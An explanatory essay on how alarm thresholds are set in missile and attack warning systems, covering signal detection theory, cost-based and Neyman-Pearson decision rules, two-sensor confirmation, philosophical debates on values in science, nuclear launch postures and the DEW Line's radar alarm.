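# Who Sets the Alarm Threshold in Attack Warning

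## What an alarm threshold decides

An attack warning system is a network of sensors, computers and people that watches for an incoming attack and alerts those who must respond to it. The best-known systems watch for ballistic missiles. The United States uses satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars to track the missile in flight. Other systems warn air-defence crews of aircraft and rockets, or tell civilians to take shelter. All of them work from ambiguous evidence, because satellites, debris and weather can produce signals that resemble an attack. The alarm threshold is the amount of evidence needed to raise an alarm, and somebody has to set it.

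A low threshold causes more false alarms, while a high one means that more real attacks are missed or reported too late for anyone to use the warning. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore choosing which mistake to risk. In nuclear warning, either mistake could be catastrophic, because a false alarm might lead a government to fire on a country that has not attacked, and a missed attack might destroy the forces and leaders needed to respond. Engineers, warning crews, military commanders and political leaders have all set thresholds at some time, and they disagree about which of them should.

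### Hits, missed attacks and false alarms

Much of the mathematics comes from radar research. Acoustics Today (2021) traces signal detection theory, the general study of such decisions, to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) describes an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it comes from noise alone or from a signal mixed with noise. Psychologists at Michigan soon applied the same reasoning to human sight and hearing, and two of them, David Green and John Swets, wrote the 1966 book that later researchers cite as "Green and Swets".

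If an attack is under way, an alarm that comes in time to use is a hit, and silence or a later alarm is a missed attack. If there is no attack, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is correct. The hit rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm in time, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless signals that raise an alarm. People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false, which can be far larger.

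Errors occur because harmless signals and attacks can look alike. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure in the eye. In their invented figures, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will alarm some healthy patients and miss some sick ones. Lowering the threshold to 20 catches more of the sick but alarms more of the healthy. No threshold fully separates the two groups, but one is still necessary because, as Swets (1992) observed in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, a yes-or-no decision has to be made from evidence that varies by degree.

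A detection curve, or receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025), researchers during the Second World War plotted each rate against the threshold, and post-war radar theorists were the first to plot one rate against the other. The curve starts in the lower left corner, where the threshold is so strict that the system hardly ever raises an alarm, and bends up to the upper right corner, where it nearly always does. The system's operating point is the point on the curve that corresponds to the threshold in use.

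Swets and colleagues give an example from breast cancer screening. A radiologist who calls a woman back when the estimated probability of cancer reaches 5% might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and call back 20 of every 100 healthy women. At a threshold of 2%, the same radiologist might catch 95 and call back 50. The lower threshold finds 15 more cancers and sends 30 more healthy women a frightening letter, but the radiologist is no better at reading X-rays.

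Better evidence, by contrast, raises the whole curve. In an experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, six general radiologists read 118 mammograms in their usual way and read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept their old hit rate and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%, or improved both rates by smaller amounts. So a better sensor can reduce both errors at once, but somebody still has to decide how to divide the gain between them.

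A filter discards signals of a recognised kind, such as radar echoes from the moon, before the threshold applies. It removes false alarms without causing missed attacks, provided that no attack can resemble what it discards. If an attack can, the filter creates missed attacks that no later adjustment of the threshold will recover. The filter's safety therefore depends heavily on how well its designers know what an attack might look like.

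With a given set of sensors and filters, planners cannot lower the probability of false alarms without raising that of missed attacks, or the reverse. This trade need not hold when designers change the equipment, so a claim that a system now has fewer false alarms means little unless one also knows how its hit rate changed. The trade is sometimes stated too strongly, as in Marsh (1985), *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a naval officer's thesis on American missile warning, which treats it as holding in general.

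### The cost rule

The curve lists the available compromises, and choosing among them requires some view of how bad each error is. Let C_miss be the cost of a missed attack and C_false the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability of attack given all the evidence at hand, and assume that this figure is calibrated, meaning that attacks really do occur that often when the system gives it. If the system raises an alarm, it errs with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

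(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

and rearranging gives the rule

alarm when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad, the system should raise an alarm when the probability of attack reaches 50%. If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1%. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed attack, it should be 90%. A 5% probability of attack may therefore be more than enough to justify an alarm for one purpose and far too low for another.

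Sensors do not supply p directly. What a sensor's designers can estimate is how much more often a given signal occurs during an attack than without one, a figure known as the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds of attack after the signal equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds beforehand, and the odds beforehand depend on the base rate, the probability of attack before anyone considers the signal. Substituting this into the cost rule gives an equivalent form:

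alarm when likelihood ratio > (P(no attack) / P(attack)) × (C_false / C_miss).

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived a more general version, which Swets and colleagues reproduce. It adds the benefit of a correct silence to C_false and the benefit of a hit to C_miss. The slope of the detection curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio of a signal that just reaches the threshold there, so the best operating point is where the slope equals the right-hand side. The threshold is stricter where the curve is steeper.

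Attacks are very rare, which pushes the alarm threshold up, but missing one is very costly, which pushes it down. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* describes the same difficulty for airport baggage screeners, who hardly ever see a bomb and must not let one through. It adds that people seem to be poor at finding the best threshold when one possibility is much rarer than the other. Because the best threshold depends on how rare attacks are, nobody can argue for one from the consequences alone. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make this point about science in general, in a debate over whether moral values should affect how much evidence a scientist demands. On the signal-detection account, they write, a threshold cannot be set without considering base rates.

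### Fixing the false-alarm rate in advance

Both forms of the rule require numbers that may not exist. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a base rate, and there is no agreed figure for the harm of a war begun by mistake. An older method needs neither number. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proposed choosing an acceptable rate for one of the errors and then finding the test that makes the other as small as possible. In attack warning, this usually means setting a maximum false-alarm rate and getting the highest hit rate possible within that limit.

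Both approaches compare the likelihood ratio with a constant. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma* states that when both hypotheses are fully specified, no test with the same false-alarm rate has a higher hit rate than such a comparison. The cost rule calculates the constant from the base rate and the costs, whereas the Neyman–Pearson method uses whatever value produces the chosen false-alarm rate.

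Neyman and Pearson called such a test a rule of behaviour. Someone who follows it will not be wrong too often in the long run, but it cannot establish whether a particular alarm is real. They compared the choice between errors to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on the severity of the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current views on ethics. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but that how to strike the balance "must be left to the investigator." In a laboratory, the investigator who picks the rate usually also uses the result. In attack warning, the engineer who tunes a radar, the officer who reads it and the president who acts on it are different people, and it is unclear which of them counts as the investigator.

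The method also does not specify which error to cap. Statistics textbooks normally take "no signal" as the hypothesis under test, which makes a false alarm a Type I error, the kind that is capped. Marsh's table reverses the labels, so that failing to strike back when under attack is the Type I error and striking back when there is no attack is Type II. A planner who capped Type I errors as she labelled them would guarantee a minimum hit rate and accept whatever false alarms came with it. Something similar has happened in aviation. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning devices commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and that manufacturers were willing to comply. Alarms became so frequent that the US Federal Aviation Administration at one point ordered airlines to shut off their collision-warning devices.

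Engineers can test a fixed false-alarm rate because harmless signals are plentiful. But the rate stays the same in a quiet year and in the middle of a war, and whether an alarm leads to a telephone call or a missile launch. It also does not fix the number of false alarms. At a rate of 0.1%, a system that receives 1,000 harmless signals a year will produce one false alarm on average, and if new sensors raise the number of signals to 10,000, it will produce ten.

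### When attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, even an accurate sensor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a warning system receives 1,000 unusual signals a year and that one signal in 100,000 comes from an attack, which amounts to one attack a century. If the sensor has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it will produce about 100 false alarms a century and, on average, 0.99 real ones, so about 1% of its alarms will be real. An officer who ignored every alarm would be right about 99% of the time but would miss the attack that the system was built to detect.

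Real detectors have shown the same pattern. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that a detector of plastic explosives in luggage, with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, would have produced about 5 million false alarms for each real bomb. They also report that aviation officials have asked whether one true alarm in twenty is enough to keep pilots responding quickly. By that standard, a warning crew has a serious attention problem if only one alarm in a hundred is real.

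The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold. If it lowers the hit rate to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, the system gives one false alarm in ten years, and about 9% of its alarms are real. But it also misses five attacks in every hundred instead of one.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. Over 100,000 signals, the stricter setting avoids 90 false alarms and misses an additional 0.04 of an attack. Only about one in 2,250 of the alarms it gives up is real, a much smaller share than among alarms overall. The looser setting is therefore better only if a missed attack is more than 2,250 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be so for a siren that sends people to a basement for an hour. It can hardly be so for an alarm that leads directly to the launch of nuclear weapons, where the two errors are similarly bad. For that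 use, even the stricter setting, with nine real alarms in a hundred, falls far short of what the cost rule requires. Anyone who picks 0.01% over 0.1% as the permitted false-alarm rate in this example is judging, perhaps without having thought about it, that a missed attack is less than 2,250 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Confirmation by a second sensor

Instead of tightening the threshold, the designers could adopt a confirmation rule, which requires a second sensor to agree before anyone passes on an alarm. Suppose the second sensor, like the first, detects 99% of attacks and mistakes 0.1% of harmless signals for attacks, and the two err independently. Both will detect an attack with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Both will mistake the same harmless signal for an attack with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The system then produces one false alarm in a thousand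 years, and about 91% of its alarms are real. The share of attacks missed roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%.

Requiring both sensors to report an attack produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the stricter single sensor, because the second sensor adds new information. Sounding an alarm if either sensor reports an attack uses the same information to protect against misses. That rule would miss one attack in 10,000 and produce two false alarms a year, and about half of one per cent of its alarms would be real.

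The U.S. confirmation rule for missile attack, called dual phenomenology, requires agreement between two sensors that rely on different physics. A 1980 U.S. Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater describes how infrared satellites detect the burning motor and ground-based radars then track the missile itself. The radars can't confirm an attack until the missile comes into view, and an alarm that arrives too late counts as a miss. The rule can therefore lose more hits than multiplying the two sensors' hit rates would suggest.

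A second sensor is also useful when it stays silent. In the example, the probability of attack is about 1% after an alarm from one sensor. It falls to about one in 10,000 if the other sensor has had a chance to see the attack and reports nothing. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* discusses four false alarms outside the Cuban missile crisis, three of which ended in a decision not to respond when space-based sensors showed no sign of an attack. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) argues that American warning satellites had until then been most useful for assuring policymakers that nobody had launched any missiles.

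These results assume that the sensors err independently, and a small departure from that assumption removes most of the gain. Suppose that one in a hundred of each sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the other sensor, such as a faulty computer that handles both data streams or a natural event that both detect. The confirmation rule doesn't catch these shared errors, which occur once in 100,000 signals, ten times as often as independent coincidences. The share of alarms that are real then drops from 91% to about 47%. If one false alarm in ten has a shared cause, the share falls to about 9%, the same as for the stricter single sensor.

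| Arrangement | Hit rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, looser threshold | 99% | 1 a year | 1% |
| One sensor, stricter threshold | 95% | 1 in 10 years | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 98% | 1 in 1,000 years | 91% |
| Two sensors, 1 in 100 false alarms shared | 98% | 1 in about 90 years | 47% |
| Two sensors, 1 in 10 false alarms shared | 98% | 1 in 10 years | 9% |

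Sensors that rely on different physics can still produce warnings that are not independent. If one processor combines their data, or one officer reads the radar display already knowing that the satellite has reported a launch, the second judgment depends partly on the first. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* raises this concern about China, where interest in fusing data from different kinds of sensor could undermine a two-sensor rule. Fusion is useful because weak traces in two sensors may together amount to a detection. But multiplying the two error rates then no longer gives a sound estimate of how often the whole system will be wrong.

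When a condition is rare, a positive result can be more likely false than true even after a second test confirms it. Swets and colleagues report calculations for employees screened for HIV, among whom about three in a thousand carried the virus. After positive results on both the best screening test and the best confirmatory test, the probability of infection was only 13%.

### Four places where a threshold can sit

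A warning system has several thresholds, controlled by different people, and a signal must pass each in turn. The first is in the sensor itself, where a circuit or program determines which returns count as an object worth reporting. Engineers usually set it. Marsh notes that the American Pave Paws radars, which look for missiles launched from submarines, detect objects and begin tracking them automatically. Commanders never hear about a signal that falls below this threshold, so later stages cannot correct a miss. The natural policy is to set the threshold low and let the later stages remove false alarms, but this sends more signals to crews who have only minutes to examine them.

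After the sensor stage, the warning crew applies release criteria, the written conditions under which it sends a missile report to its users. These may include a confirmation rule, a minimum number of missiles or a required level of confidence. An engineer may draft the criteria, but a military command normally has to approve them, and a crew that follows them exactly has little discretion. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* is an essay on the rules of the command that runs American nuclear forces. It describes instructions that set out how dual phenomenology determines the threat level of a possible missile event detected from space, and which chain the report then follows.

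Commanders who receive the report then make their own assessment. In the American system that Marsh described in 1985, this could involve a missile display conference, then a threat assessment conference, and finally a missile attack conference, each with its own threshold. According to Marsh, display conferences had become more frequent partly because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had revised the criteria for calling them, which would raise the count even if the sensors made no more mistakes than before. Linn Sennott and a colleague, Crissey, had treated every such conference as a false alarm in their estimates of the risk of accidental war. Marsh objected that the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning centre, defined a false alarm differently. The number of false alarms therefore depends on the stage at which they are counted, which affects any comparison between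 figures.

Thresholds in people's heads are harder to inspect than thresholds in software. In the 1970s the U.S. Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had 121 technicians look for cracks in them with ultrasound. According to Swets and colleagues, the technicians' operating points were scattered widely, from people who hardly ever reported a false crack to people who reported one nearly every time. Accuracy also differed between bases, but nobody had given the technicians a common threshold. Warning officers train far more closely together, so the result does not transfer directly, but it shows how widely trained people can differ when each sets their own threshold.

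The last place is the response rule, which sets what forces or the public must do when an alarm of a given level arrives. It changes C_false and C_miss, and with them the right threshold everywhere else, without altering the evidence. Marsh points out that bombers depend on early warning to get into the air before missiles arrive. Because a commander can recall them, a false alarm that sends them up does fairly little harm, and a low threshold makes sense. Ballistic missiles can't be recalled, so the same false alarm could start a nuclear war under launch on warning, a posture that allows a government to launch nuclear forces on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed. In Marsh's model of the American system, accidental nuclear war was not very probable under a more restrictive policy, launch-under-attack, and significantly more likely under launch on warning. The ranking is easier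 to believe than any particular probability, because the model had to assume how often alarms occur and how long people take to resolve them.

A response rule can also contain several thresholds. Swets and colleagues suggest this for medicine, where a doctor might order another scan at a low probability of disease and a biopsy at a higher one. Under a military equivalent, officers would wake the duty commander at a 1% probability of attack, put bomber crews in their aircraft at 10%, and take irreversible action only at a level of certainty that two sensors might not provide.

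## The case for engineers, for operators and for political leaders

Engineers, warning crews and commanders usually control particular thresholds because they build or run the equipment. That is a weak reason if choosing a threshold is a policy decision. Philosophers of science have debated a very similar question since about 1950, namely whether an expert can declare the evidence strong enough without also judging how much each possible mistake would matter.

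### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting a probability

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that no scientist can accept a hypothesis without making a value judgment. Evidence never fully verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also asked how sure the builders of the first atomic bomb had needed to be that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question in those terms. One could ask the same of whoever sets the threshold in a warning radar. Statistical custom does not settle how sure they need to be, because the usual significance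 levels, according to a textbook that Rudner quotes, became "established in practice without any rigid theoretical justification."

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a sample give some probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. The hypothesis does not specify a use, so no single verdict suits both, and the strictest user's standard would be wrong for everyone else. Jeffrey's remedy was to give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each decide according to what they stood to lose. Bomber and missile commanders are in much the same position as the doctor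 and the vet. On Jeffrey's view, a warning centre that puts the probability of attack at 5% should report only that figure.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 5% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also conceded that reporting probabilities would raise great practical difficulties. Rudner's point has some force in a warning centre, because somebody must decide that the model behind the 5% can be trusted before reporting the figure.

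Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, defended Rudner's side by arguing that researchers run inductive risk even before they have a probability to report, when they choose methods and classify data. Inductive risk is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas's main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven members of the 1990 panel, which a contractor assembled at the paper industry's request, disagreed so often that they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after their count.

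A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will tend to underestimate the danger, and one who calls every borderline slide cancerous will exaggerate it. Officials who receive only the final count cannot weigh the consequences of that choice, so Douglas thinks the expert has to. She adds that because people treat a scientist's statement as authoritative and act on it, a scientist who ignores the foreseeable consequences of error is evading a responsibility that everyone else has.

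### With minutes left

The program in a warning radar discards most returns before any person sees them, so nobody receives a probability for those returns. Jeffrey's doctor and vet could apply different standards because both received the test result. To give military users the same freedom, engineers would have to set the sensor to report the weakest evidence any user wants and let the other users ignore what they do not need.

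Time is the other obstacle. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, describe a window of 30 minutes after warning of a missile attack. The launch sequence takes at least five, which leaves at most 25 for detection, the operator's assessment, the call to the president and the president's decision. In their fictional scene at a Colorado base, a sergeant has less than two minutes to evaluate and report an alert. Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, estimate that the president would have at most 20 minutes to decide, and possibly none if the missiles come from submarines near the coast. A president who hears "5%" under those conditions must decide immediately what response it justifies.

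Jeffrey's division of labour can still work if the users settle their standards beforehand. A president, for example, could decide what probability of attack would justify sending up the bombers. The actual probability is harder to work out in advance because it depends on the base rate, which changes with political events. Radar engineers have no special knowledge of those events.

American warning officers do not seem to pass on a number either. According to Falcone and colleagues, the White House receives an alert when the sensor data indicate "medium or high confidence" of a threat. Whoever decides where medium confidence begins has set a threshold, and a president who hears only the phrase cannot recover the evidence behind it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers to policy makers have to make value judgments for practical reasons,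 partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. CREATE (2022), a homeland-security research centre at the University of Southern California, points out that even when an algorithm scores airline passengers for extra screening, officials must still set a cutoff.

So Rudner and Douglas have the stronger argument about attack warning. But this does not show who should make the value judgment, since an engineer might make it better than a president would.

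### What engineers know

Engineers are best placed to know what changing the threshold will do, because they can replay a year of recorded harmless signals at a new setting and count the alarms before anyone adopts it. Swets and colleagues recommend measuring a detector's accuracy separately from its balance between missed attacks and false alarms. An engineer who does this can tell a commander whether a proposed improvement comes from a better sensor or only from trading one kind of error for the other. A program also applies the same threshold every time.

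However, engineers know the false-alarm rate much better than the hit rate, because they can observe many harmless signals but few missile launches. Falcone and colleagues point out that launches are too rare to train a learned system, so its designers would have to use simulations based on intelligence about foreign missiles. Its estimated hit rate would then depend largely on those simulations, and a system trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one.

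Engineers' estimates of false alarms have also varied widely. In a declassified study published by the National Security Archive (2019), analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas called the probability of a false alarm from any one warning system "negligible" and the probability of matching false alarms from two systems "infinitesimal". But Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on President Nixon's National Security Council staff, wrote that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. He expected about one false alarm a year from the new warning satellites.

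Engineers cannot estimate the base rate from sensor data, and the best-known method that works without it is extremely cautious. This is the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which minimises the largest expected loss that any state of the world could cause. Jeffrey objected that the rule treats Nature as a malevolent opponent, though this is less absurd in attack warning, where there is an opponent. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) illustrates the rule's caution with an example in which harmless cases score 0 on average and the cases to be detected score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the two errors are equally bad, minimax puts the threshold at 1. A warning system with these scores would catch 84% of attacks and raise an alarm at 16% of harmless signals, even in a year when nobody had any reason to attack.

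### What operators see

A crew on duty may know that a neighbour has announced a missile test or that a technician is repairing the radar. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant who checks each alert against the sensor's settings and raw output. Such checks can catch errors that no designer foresaw. Such experience is the main reason to leave operators some discretion.

However, psychologists have generally found that people adjust thresholds poorly to circumstances. In signal-detection experiments, observers shift their criterion, or internal threshold, when one event becomes rarer or one error carries a larger penalty, but usually by less than the cost rule warrants.

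Adjusting the threshold only partway can more than double the number of errors. Suppose that, in Kaivanto and Steel's example, one signal in 100 comes from an attack and the two errors are equally bad. The cost rule then puts the threshold at 3.3. Over 10,000 signals, that setting produces about 95 errors, nearly all of them missed attacks. An observer who starts at 1 and moves only halfway to 3.3 makes about 213 errors, most of them false alarms. An observer who stays at 1 makes almost 1,600.

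It is hard to say which way a warning officer would err. Adjusting too little for the rarity of attacks leads to too many alarms, and adjusting too little for the cost of a miss leads to too few, so the two errors partly cancel. Laboratory observers also tend to get many trials and quick feedback, whereas a missile-warning officer may serve a whole career without seeing an attack.

Automation could remove the operators' main advantage. In Falcone and colleagues' scene, new software has cut the sergeant off from the raw data. They warn that an algorithm may report only whether an attack is in progress. Because it will nearly always report "no attack" and nearly always be right, users will overestimate its accuracy. If one signal in 100,000 were an attack, a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999% of the time. A sergeant who sees only the algorithm's verdict can still weigh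 it against outside knowledge, such as news of a test, but cannot check whether the sensor has made a mistake.

### What leaders answer for

Political leaders have the best claim to weigh the harm of a mistaken launch against that of a lost deterrent. Either harm would fall on whole populations, and in a democracy voters can at least remove a leader whose judgment they reject, which they cannot do with a contractor or a sergeant.

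It is doubtful that a president can exercise that judgment during an alert. In 1978 Pentagon analysts studied a plan to launch land-based missiles before Soviet warheads could destroy them. According to the National Security Archive, they found that the president and any potential successor would have to know the attack assessment systems thoroughly and be ready to decide in very little time. If communications with the president failed, authority would have to pass quickly to a properly briefed survivor. The analysts thought a president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate, but that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

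Secrecy weakens the claim to accountability, because voters cannot judge a threshold that their government keeps secret. In 1975 Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials preferred to keep Moscow unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. A report that year by RAND, a research institute that advises the military, favoured developing the ability to launch before impact but not declaring such a policy. According to the report, planners still had to settle "the attack assessment thresholds for considering launch commitment", including whether to require confirmed nuclear explosions on American soil. Russia has since published some of its launch conditions.

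### How the launch posture changes the stakes

Leaders control whether they must act before the warheads land, which matters more than any radar setting. Marsh's thesis treated launch under attack as a more restrictive policy than launch on warning, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two identically during the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the posture, said commanders following launch under attack would in practice have waited for some confirmation.

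Supporters of launching missiles before incoming warheads arrived saw the posture mainly as a deterrent. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, argued in the early 1970s that the Soviet Union would be less tempted to attack American missile silos if the missiles might be gone when its warheads arrived. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, thought that merely having the capability would make such an attack "relatively risky and unattractive". Paul Nitze worried more than most about the silos, but he called the posture "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. The United States added a launch-under-attack option to its nuclear war plan in October 1979. William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, wanted it withdrawn because the warning systems were "just not good enough" and the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

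The case for early launch depends on how many missiles would survive if the president waited. Montoya and Kemp simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American silos 10,000 times for each of four scenarios, assuming that no Russian missile would fail. About 205 American missiles survived when Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, and about 102 survived when it fired all its deployed ballistic missiles. They estimate that hitting Russian nuclear forces would take about 300 of the 400 American missiles, leaving 100 for other targets. After an all-out attack, most of those forces would have fired already, so the surviving 102 could cover the remaining targets. They conclude that launch under attack makes the United States more likely to fire only when the warning is false, because it would retaliate against a real attack anyway.

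That last step assumes that someone could still give the order. A 1981 Pentagon study considered an attack by submarine-launched missiles on American command and communications. It found that, in one scenario, leaders would have 3.5 minutes to assess the warning, decide and send the order, and that no available combination of systems was fast enough. This supports better communications as much as early launch, but it means that counting missiles is not enough.

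Under the cost rule, the launch posture affects every threshold set beneath it. Suppose that under launch on warning a false alarm costs 100 units because it starts a war by mistake, and a missed warning costs 100 because the retaliatory force is lost. The threshold is 50%. Now suppose that the force would survive and that leaders wait for proof, so that a missed warning costs 2 units and a false alarm costs 1. The threshold falls to 33% and, more importantly, the worst mistake in setting it costs 2 units instead of 100. The comparison leaves out the harm of the attack itself because, as Montoya and Kemp observe, launching before the first explosion would not reduce the number of explosions on American soil. Early warning would still help to get bombers into the air and leaders to safety. Hart and Goldwater's 1980 Senate report likewise advised separating warning from response.

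Falcone and colleagues, a U.S. Navy officer and three civilians, propose a policy called "decide-under-attack", which they credit to Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD. When a warning arrives, the president could order some or all of the nuclear forces to carry out a delayed attack, then cancel it if the warning proves false. If the warning is real and the president dies or loses contact with the forces, the forces could still carry out the order. Falcone and colleagues want the delay to last until better evidence arrives, such as agreement from more sensors or proof that a warhead has landed. A warning officer could report at once and keep checking, without fearing that a correction would come too late.

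In one example, submarines and land-based missiles get ready while the bombers stay on the ground, to limit escalation if the warning is false. Bombers usually go first because they can be recalled, but launching them can still alarm the other side.

The proposal leaves open who would judge the evidence if the president could not. If the order lapsed without confirmation, an attacker could prevent retaliation by cutting communications. If it took effect unless the president cancelled it, a false alarm and a communications failure might together start a war. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake an attack across several systems, provoke the order and then disrupt communications. They reply that the delay would give the president time to find another channel, which should still exist because no warheads would have landed. If the officers holding the order judged the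 evidence themselves, there would still be a threshold for launching, but they would set it.

### Error limits and tuning

In an intermediate arrangement, leaders weigh the costs of errors and set limits on them, and engineers use the detection curve to find the best setting within those limits. If leaders fix only the false-alarm rate, the engineers have a Neyman–Pearson problem, and Kaivanto and Steel note that they can read the highest attainable hit rate off the curve. In their example, a limit of 1% puts the threshold at about 2.3 and gives a hit rate of 37%. If leaders find that intolerable and ask for 90%, they must accept false alarms on 24% of harmless signals.

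If leaders insist on 1% and 90%, no threshold will meet both. The engineers would need a sensor that separates the two averages by about 3.6 standard deviations instead of 2, and leaders are better off learning this from a budget request than during an alert.

Leaders can also check the engineers' work by calculating backwards. From the base rate and the threshold, they can work out how many times worse a missed attack must be than a false alarm for that threshold to be the best choice. Kaivanto and Steel call this reverse engineering. If one signal in 1,000 comes from an attack, a threshold of 2.5 in their example is right only if a missed attack is about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. At 2.0, it must be about 135 times as bad. An engineer might lower the threshold from 2.5 to 2.0 only to simplify the software, and Kaivanto and Steel cite philosophers who warn against inferring motives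 from thresholds. But the system would then behave as if somebody had decided that missed attacks were nearly three times as bad as before.

An alarm threshold suited to peacetime may be wrong in a crisis, when an attack is more likely but a false alarm is also more dangerous. Leaders could approve a peacetime and a crisis threshold in advance and name the officer who may switch between them. That officer would then have to decide how much tension counts as a crisis.

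## Thule, 1960, and the filter for moon echoes

Radar engineers set an alarm threshold for bombers in the Arctic before anyone watched for missiles there. The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, a chain of radars from Alaska to Baffin Island in eastern Canada, began operating in 1957. F. Robert Naka designed its automatic alarm at Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and described the work in *Distant-Early-Warning Line Radars* (Naka and Ward, 2000).

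### A bell for the Arctic radars

An ordinary air-defence radar station needed several hundred people, but the planners wanted to run each DEW station with ten. Those ten would have other jobs, so they could not watch a screen all day. People were also bad at watching screens. In one test at the laboratory, subjects sat in a small dark room and pressed a button whenever a needle moved, which happened about 60 times an hour. After 20 minutes they were missing 40% of the signals.

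The engineers therefore built a device they called a radalarm. It fed the radar's output to a meter, whose needle moved further as the signal grew stronger. A technician could adjust a second needle, which marked the threshold. When the needles touched, they closed a circuit that rang a bell.

Naka wrote the procedure for setting the threshold and aimed for one false alarm a day. The radar tested 100 directions and six distance bands on each turn of the antenna, and the antenna turned twice a minute, which makes 1,728,000 decisions a day. Each decision could therefore have only about a six-in-ten-million chance of producing a false alarm. From that figure, the engineers could calculate how strong an echo had to be for the radar to detect an aircraft on 90% of sweeps. A B-29 bomber would return an echo that strong at about 70 nautical miles, and combining several sweeps would raise the detection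 rate above 99%.

This is the Neyman–Pearson method, though Naka and Ward do not say who chose the limit of one a day or why. Ordinary air-defence radars of the period produced one false alarm every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, because their crews could wait for the next sweep to check whether a blip was real.

Small adjustments to the needle greatly changed the false alarm rate. In one test, a setting of 35 gave two false alarms an hour, 40 gave about one a week, and at 50 the testers observed none. The higher settings also needed a stronger echo for the same hit rate.

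The calculation covered only electrical noise in the receiver. When crews trained in Illinois, they plugged the radar into the same power supply as the heating and ventilation compressors, which set off many false alarms as they started. On the line itself, a second type of radar covered the low-altitude gaps between stations. Its designers had angled the antennas and added a filter to reject slow-moving birds, but birds and bush pilots still set off many alarms. These radars went out of service after a few years.

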